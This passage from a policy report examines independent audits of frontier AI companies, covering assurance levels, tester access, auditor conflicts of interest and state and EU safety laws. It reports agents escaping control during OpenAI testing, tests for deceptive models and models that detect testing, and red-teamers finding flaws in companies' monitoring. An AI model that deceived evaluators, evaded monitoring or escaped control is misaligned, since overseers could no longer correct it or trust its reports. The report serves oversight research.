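A yearly review is slow for this industry, though. Anthropic revised its policy several times in 2026, so a reviewer would have to check each decision against the version in force when it was made. Homewood and colleagues also discuss starting a review whenever a company releases a major model, which would catch problems sooner.

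### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine security, computing hardware and decision-making as well as models. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. In the table, "black-box" access means auditors can only send requests and see the results, "grey-box" means they can also see some of the model's inner workings, and "white-box" means they can see all of them.

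| Level | Duration | Access | Scope | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks, up to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off, and a few unpublished documents | One system and the decisions about it | Auditors can find glaring problems but mostly take the company's word. |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, past incidents and staff interviews | One or more systems and wider company practices | Auditors can find negligence and cherry-picked results, but assume that the company isn't deceiving them. |
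| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | The whole company | Auditors can find most concealment, but could miss very sophisticated deception. |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | The whole company, checked by several independent teams | The findings should hold even if a company with ample resources tries to cheat. |

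At AAL-1, auditors could send the filter their 299 requests. At AAL-2, they could also repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the filter they examined is the one in use. At AAL-3, they would see if someone later switched it off. At AAL-4, they could look for hidden copies of the model running without the filter.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which could be defined as companies that in the past year have produced a system within three months of the state of the art. Its authors expected AAL-2 to be practical by about mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible but might become so in early and late 2027, respectively, if serious investment started soon. They suggest that governments may eventually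 need AAL-4 to verify a US-China agreement on AI safety.

Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000–$600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. A company that trains frontier models can easily afford AAL-2, so the staff time and the loss of secrecy probably matter more.

A level describes how thorough the audit was, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could find with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. The levels are useful mainly because "independently audited" could otherwise mean anything from three weeks of API access to several years inside the company.

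### What testers have been able to do

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the terms that developers gave to outside testers, partly from the companies' own survey answers.

| Developer and model | Testers | Deepest access | Longest continuous access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named, including METR, Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A version with no filters and no training to refuse | Two to three weeks | Testers need no approval for tests they run on the released model. OpenAI reviews findings from before release. |
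| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Versions from before release | Not given | After company review, with possible redactions |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | The model with its filters off | Three to five weeks | Google DeepMind's staff rated the severity of the findings and wrote internal reports. |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | A version with no filters and no training to refuse | More than five weeks | After company review, with possible redactions |

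The institute found no mention of outside testing for the Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba models it examined.

The British and American government bodies tested what GPT-5 could do in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and how well its safeguards held. Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI models, tested it for covert and deceptive behaviour. These tests finished only after OpenAI had begun using the model widely inside the company, so they came too late to prevent any harm from that use. Apollo and the British institute both checked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs of misalignment and for whether it could tell that it was being tested.

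METR's pre-release tests in 2026 were also short. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) again had ten business days and gave the model five tasks. In both cases METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR stated that its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, although a reader who sees METR's name in a safety report could easily assume that it was.

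METR has also tested safeguards as an adaptive attacker would. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring and also found new vulnerabilities. Results like these are more informative about a filter than a percentage is, because the testers could change tactics as they learned.

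After the Hugging Face attack, three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, as they explain in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation would need much more, and that investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

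The deepest access so far began in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, their access is almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

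That is a real change, because Anthropic had a veto over METR's earlier reviews of its risk reports. One of these, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was published under the old terms five days after the announcement. The review was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic did not redact anything.

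### Have reviews changed a company's conclusions?

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows what a reviewer can find. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none believed the model met the threshold.

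METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with this. The lowest answer employees could choose was a chance of less than 50% within three months, so even a unanimous result would have left room for a large risk. Anthropic followed up with the five employees who had at first given a higher answer. METR thought this could push answers towards lower risk, although it saw no sign of strong pressure. One of the five never directly answered the question, so METR considered the published statement inaccurate.

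METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement and updated its review on that basis, but its conclusion did not change. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating dangerous research. In March, METR (2026) had likewise said that it would have been less confident about the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. Evidence from public use is not available before a release, when it would be most useful.

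Anthropic's September reassessment of its hacking incidents comes closest to a reversed conclusion. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* points out that it contradicted the company's July explanation. Preparing for METR's investigation helped uncover the fourth incident, but Anthropic made the new diagnosis itself and might have done so without METR.

The August risk report is a stronger example of why private access matters. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have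 told readers more. The wording mattered because Anthropic's threshold was a doubling. The review may have influenced Anthropic's announcement five days later that it had met the threshold, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report, but Zvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

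### Secrets, security, expertise and standards

Companies object that a proper check would expose trade secrets. Anthropic says that some of its safety evidence would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of its training, is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues reply that financial auditors and companies considering a merger already handle such material by reading it in isolated "clean rooms" and publishing only their conclusions. They think auditors should assume the worst if a company refuses access without a good reason.

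This helps the auditor more than the reader. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, which is less clear in most company reports.

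Security is a more serious objection because every reviewer with access is another possible source of leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to steal data from the bank Capital One. METR itself reported two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

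Companies can reduce this risk by having reviewers work on company premises and equipment, recording which files they open, and limiting each reviewer's access to what they need. Anthropic's arrangement with METR includes some of these measures. Reviewers can also improve security, as they did when they found weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring.

Few people have the expertise to do this work. In the short term, a lead auditor can hire specialists for subjects such as biology, and an accounting firm can work with an AI evaluator. Anthropic already uses the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as well as METR. But METR, a small organisation, has done most of the published reviews described here, so a blind spot there could affect what the public knows about several companies. Repeatable tests would help because other experts could check the results. Irene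 Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

The lack of an agreed standard is a harder problem. A compliance reviewer can use the company's own policy as the standard, but only if the policy is specific. If it is too vague, the reviewer can report that compliance is impossible to determine, which is itself useful. Brundage and colleagues also point to AEF-1, a first set of standards for frontier AI evaluations, which covers matters such as conflicts of interest. But a standard for how evaluators work wouldn't settle how safe a model has to be. If the invented filter received a million harmful requests and blocked 99% of them, as the company claimed, it would still let 10,000 through. An auditor could confirm both figures, but someone would still have to decide whether 10,000 was too many.

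## Can an auditor hired by the company be independent?

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised President Trump that they would bring in outside auditors. They made the promise by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Under the accord, each company finds its own auditor, and an auditor may be reluctant to criticise the company that hired it.

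### What the companies promised

The accord describes four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises:

1. The company runs internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, both in training and in use. The controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
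2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

In the third layer, the outsider is asked only to assess whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so an auditor could confirm that it complies without considering whether they are adequate.

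The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the two sides of the American debate read the accord very differently. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

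### The deadlines and the missing details

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. SpaceX has now replaced xAI on the list of companies.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
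| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

Oddly, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards to audit against, and before the board committee has met to discuss the accord. Executives could therefore choose the auditor and negotiate the scope by themselves. For financial audits, American law requires a committee of independent directors to appoint, pay and oversee the auditor. Google, Meta and Nvidia already do this for their accounts, so they could easily do the same for AI safety.

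The White House statement, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, doesn't name any auditors. Anthropic had already named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as its evaluators in an October announcement, which also said it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Other signatories also use outside testers. Because the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", a company might argue that its existing testing arrangement is enough.

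Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Desai, the head of the audit firm Schellman, adds that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The four layers also don't mention publication, so a company could send a damning report to its board committee and tell the public only that an audit took place.

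### How a company can influence its auditor

A company that hires its own auditor can influence the result without anyone lying. It can choose a firm known for being easy to work with, decline to renew the contract, decide which documents and staff the auditor sees, or define the scope to exclude the most worrying system. Desai adds the case of a firm that helped design the controls and then has to judge its own work.

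Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture shows how an evaluator can have several commercial ties to the company it evaluates. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing safeguards. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

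Accenture therefore has reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, because it would like the evaluation work to continue and much of its own business may come to depend on Claude. Being a customer could also make it stricter, since a dangerous or unreliable model would hurt Accenture too. But a customer mostly cares about harm to itself and its clients, and most of the harm from a stolen model or an engineered pandemic would fall on other people.

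Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report, and that pooled or government funding would be better than paying them itself. A month later, it said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Accenture meets that test. The fees might be small for Accenture as a whole but very important to Faculty.

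METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, but it has personal ties to them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR. Critics in the White House and the industry also object to METR's links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money and people into AI safety.

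Some ties between auditors and AI companies are unavoidable because the field is small and many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a company that builds them. Choosing auditors with fewer ties, as critics want, would mean choosing people with less experience, whom a company may find easier to mislead.

An unpaid evaluator can also depend on the company for access. METR can do its most important work at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. Anthropic said its heavy redactions to METR's November assessment were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate reason. But METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't check which interpretation fits best, and changing who pays METR wouldn't let them see the evidence.

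### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies hire their own auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. Certain plants needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator.

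The researchers took 473 plants and randomly moved 233 of them to a new system, while the rest kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, which was enough to pay for proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical team went back to measure a random sample of the same pollution sources again.
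- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The false readings tended to fall just under the limit, where an auditor would put them to protect a client without attracting attention.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from getting rid of bad auditors. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with how much plants differ, but the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts.

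### Would it work for AI?

The experiment shows that the conflict of interest can ruin a whole audit system, and that changing the auditors' incentives can repair much of the damage. The conflict has the same cause in AI. But there is no evidence that AI evaluators are misreporting on anything like the scale seen in Gujarat, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence. METR's reviewers also have reputations to protect among people who read their work closely, which was probably less true of the auditors who measured smoke from textile factories.

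The re-checks are harder to apply to AI. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the two numbers. It can also repeat some AI tests, such as measuring the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks. But the most important findings are often judgements, such as whether a model could plausibly sabotage its developer's research, and two honest teams could disagree about those.

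Suppose an auditor will lose a contract worth *V* if it reports a serious problem. A regulator re-checks a share *q* of audits, and a re-check exposes a false report with probability *d*. If the penalty for being caught is *P*, the expected penalty for a false report is *q* × *d* × *P*. An auditor that cares only about money is therefore better off reporting the problem only if *P* is more than *V* / (*q* × *d*).

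If, to use invented figures, the contract is worth $2 million, one audit in five is re-checked and a re-check has a 90% chance of exposing a dishonest report, the penalty has to exceed about $11 million. If the finding is a matter of judgement and the chance of exposure falls to 30%, the penalty has to exceed about $33 million, which could bankrupt a small evaluator. Random assignment and pooled payment reduce *V* instead. If a critical report no longer loses the auditor any business, *V* is close to zero and even a small penalty is enough. Changing who chooses and pays the auditor would therefore help AI audits more than it helped factory audits, because re-checks alone are less likely to keep AI auditors honest.

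The AI industry also has far fewer companies and auditors. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so an auditor could go a long time without returning to any one of them. With six signatories and perhaps a handful of capable evaluators, a random draw would soon send an auditor back to the same company, or to one where a close relative of the auditor's staff sits on the board. The organiser would have to rule out some pairings, and a company that could object to pairings would regain some control over who audits it.

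The biggest difference is that Gujarat's regulator could punish plants after an audit report, while nobody has that power over companies under the accord. The heaviest polluters had the most to fear from the regulator, which probably explains why they made most of the cuts in pollution. Truthful audits of AI companies might still change what boards, customers and investors do, but the experiment provides no evidence about that.

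It also tested the changes as a package. A company that copied only one, such as the re-checks, couldn't expect the same result.

### Ways to make auditors more independent

People have proposed several remedies, most of them borrowed from other industries.

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of commercial ties | Readers can see the conflict and allow for it. | The conflict itself |
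| Accreditation | An outside body checks that the auditor is competent and impartial. | The company still chooses and pays. |
| Rotation | An auditor has less to gain from a long relationship, and its successor may find what it missed. | Few firms can take over, and each needs time to learn the company's systems. |
| Pooled payment | The company can't use the fee as a reward or a threat. | It may still choose the auditor and control what it sees. |
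| Public appointment | The company can't choose a lenient auditor. | Politicians may put pressure on whoever makes the appointment. |
| Industry standards body | All members face the same rules and tests. | The members may control the body. |
| Licensed private verifiers | The government can withdraw a lax verifier's licence. | Companies can look for the most lenient one with a licence. |

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and companies could do it when they announce their auditors this month. Desai wants assessors to disclose relevant commercial relationships before work begins and document how they manage conflicts. She also wants independent reviews of the assessors' own work. Readers who knew that an evaluator was also its client's biggest customer for a product would probably read a favourable report more carefully. But disclosure helps little if every available evaluator has some tie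 to the company.

In a useful variant of rotation, the auditor would get a fixed term of, say, three years that the company could neither cancel nor renew. The auditor would then have no contract to protect, at least with that client. It might still hope to sell the company other services afterwards, so the contract would need to forbid that for a while.

Pooled payment wouldn't cost much. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their second level of assurance costs $1 million or more. At $1 million each, auditing all six signatories once a year would cost around $6 million, and even $60 million would be a very small expense for companies of this size. Deciding who holds the money and assigns the auditors is harder. If the companies run the pool together, they could jointly favour lenient auditors, so the pool needs an organiser that doesn't answer to them.

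A government agency could re-check auditors' work. *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, an earlier recommendation from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, favours federal support for independent auditing, including help with access to systems, computing power and training. It also recommends that the government be able to run evaluations itself and step in if private auditors fall short. This would give the government the skill to re-check audits, and it is less drastic than having officials appoint every auditor.

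An auditor who is independent of the company may still face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the federal centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to an office of the White House. An administration that wants American companies to move fast might prefer an auditor who finds few problems, while an administration that has quarrelled with a company might prefer an auditor who finds many. Fixed terms and a published method for assigning auditors would reduce that risk.

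### A FINRA for AI, or a market of licensed verifiers

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private non-profit that oversees American brokers. It writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), citing CNN, reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release.

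An AI industry body modeled on FINRA could hire specialists on industry salaries and update its tests quickly, and a single company could no longer pick its own examiner. But FINRA's power comes from the state. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, so expulsion can end a business, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. Without legal backing, membership in an AI version would be voluntary, and a company that disliked a test result could leave. The founding members could also write rules that suit large companies and keep out smaller competitors.

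In September, Elon Musk suggested a different version in which leading American and Chinese companies would test each other's models. Rivals have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate what they find and to learn each other's secrets. Curi reports that some people think the idea is unlikely to happen because competition is so fierce.

Under a system of licensed private verifiers, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations to check for them. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call a version of this "regulatory markets". Companies must buy the service from a licensed verifier but can choose which one. Verifiers then compete to find cheaper and better methods, which is valuable because nobody knows the best method yet.

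Licensed verifiers might also compete to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. A regulator would need to re-check verifiers' work to notice when one passes too many companies, and re-checks have the difficulties described above. Assigning licensed verifiers to companies at random would remove much of the temptation, but it would also weaken the competition that is supposed to improve verification methods.

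### Should voluntary audits come first?

Supporters of the accord have a decent practical case. Nobody has run enough full audits of frontier developers to know what a good standard would look like, and a law written now might lock in a poor method. Voluntary audits can start in weeks, train more auditors and show which kinds of access matter. METR's team is already working inside Anthropic, though no law requires it. A White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise, and that they hadn't yet agreed among themselves on what they wanted. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework a positive step in many ways, although he thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

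Critics mostly accept that outside audits are useful but object to relying on them. Henry Papadatos, the executive director of SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' efforts were good but depended on their goodwill, which he didn't think was enough. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." She wants measurement standards, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix the faults and a clear division of responsibilities. The accord partly covers the duty to fix faults, since the board committee is supposed to make sure it happens, but the company still decides what counts as fixed.

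The critics' argument is stronger for the cases that matter most. A company has little reason to resist an audit that finds small faults. But if an auditor concludes that a nearly finished model is too dangerous to release, the company could lose a lot of money. Under a voluntary system, it can dispute the finding, narrow the audit's scope or change auditors the next year. Voluntary audits also miss companies that never sign up. The six do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer.

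Starting with voluntary audits is still better than waiting, as long as they produce evidence about how well auditing works. To provide that evidence, companies would have to publish the auditor's name, fee and other business with the company, the audit's scope, and whether they removed anything from the report. If several auditors later complained about the same restriction, lawmakers would know what to prohibit.

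Some of the people calling for better audits also sell them. Desai's firm does, as her article discloses, and she would gain from rules that require accredited assessors. Booz Allen, a contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients, and its head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations leave out critical components. Their criticisms may well be right, and people who do audits know a lot about how they go wrong. But an audit firm gains more from some remedies than from others. The ones Desai recommends, such as minimum qualifications, disclosure and quality review, would make the work more credible, but the client would still choose and pay the auditor, whereas the Gujarat experiment changed both of those arrangements.

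## What does the law add to a company's own policy?

Nobody can fine a company for breaking the White House accord. Under California's SB 53, the state can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. All three laws require developers to publish a framework and follow it, but let them decide most of its content.

### California's SB 53

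SB 53 covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall only on large ones, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law as enacted, sets out what a large developer must do:

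- Publish and follow a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use.
- Publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified model.
- Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
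- Publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification.
- Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework.

A smaller frontier developer does not need a framework, but it must publish basic facts about each new model and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk. Revenue and computing power are practical thresholds because they are fairly easy to check, but a company below either one could still build a dangerous model. Starting in January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

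Only the attorney general can sue for this penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company that barely qualifies as large, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

A company has a defence for a false statement if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time, but it has no such defence for failing to follow its framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a court might therefore excuse OpenAI's statement that it had complied but still penalise the company for the missing safeguards.

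The 30-day rule also leaves a gap. Developers don't have to announce changes in advance, so a company could apparently relax part of its policy, release a model under the new version and explain the change four weeks later. But the state could argue that the published version still applied on the day of release.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act uses largely the same text as SB 53, but the amended version from the New York State Legislature requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. To operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that the regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can write further rules. The office could therefore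 decide how much detail is enough.

Penalties in New York reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original law allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, adds a compulsory audit. Large developers must publish a framework and, from 2028, hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the company can make it work on the premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

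The Illinois rules fix two of the accord's weaknesses by requiring publication and addressing conflicts of interest. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and it is unclear whether being a major customer, as Accenture is of Anthropic, counts as a financial interest.

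Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. The law does require independent verification of compliance, but it doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate.

Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Developers are unlikely to run a separate safety programme for the rest of the country, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as a de facto national standard.

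### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more control over what a company's policy contains. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's July 2025 code of practice gives developers a way to meet their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

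Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. This is probably why OpenAI covers manipulation and loss of control in its separate governance framework. It also means Anthropic can't leave cyberattacks out of its European framework.

For each risk, a signatory normally has to define measurable tiers and explain which level of risk it accepts and why, with a safety margin. It must also estimate when its models will reach the next tier. The European Commission's AI Office receives the unredacted framework and, usually before release, a report on each model. Qualified outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

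The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

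These powers are very new. The Commission took two years to fine X under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, so a large AI fine this year would be surprising.

| | California, SB 53 (enacted September 2025) | New York, RAISE Act (amended 2026) | Illinois (signed July 2026) | EU AI Act and code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Disclosure statements in January 2027, frameworks and audits in January 2028 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
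| Content of the framework | How the developer approaches ten subjects | How it handles the same subjects, in detail | As in California | Usually measurable risk tiers, with reasons for accepting each risk |
| Outside check | The developer describes how it uses third parties. | As in California | A yearly compliance audit | Outside evaluation of most new models, and the Commission can run its own. |
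| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

European developers still write their own risk tiers and initially decide what risk to accept. But the European Commission can find those choices inadequate, while California's attorney general can mostly only check whether a company followed its own written policy.

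### What regulators have done so far

The public doesn't know how many incidents companies have reported to California. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to start publishing its yearly anonymised summaries until January 2027.

Investigations are more visible. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office is also monitoring whether the wider industry complies with state law. Cheng (2026) reports in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta said his office was looking "very closely" at Anthropic too.

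The Federal Trade Commission enforces a national ban on deceptive business practices. It was likely to escalate its own probe of OpenAI and other developers, according to reports Duball cites in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI and the foundation that controls it. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law. It doesn't cite SB 53, which makes sense because the Hugging Face attack may not meet that law's definition of a critical safety incident, and the older laws don't require a death.

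Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The two sides may argue over what counts as an incident or a disclosure, since OpenAI said in September that it had notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models.

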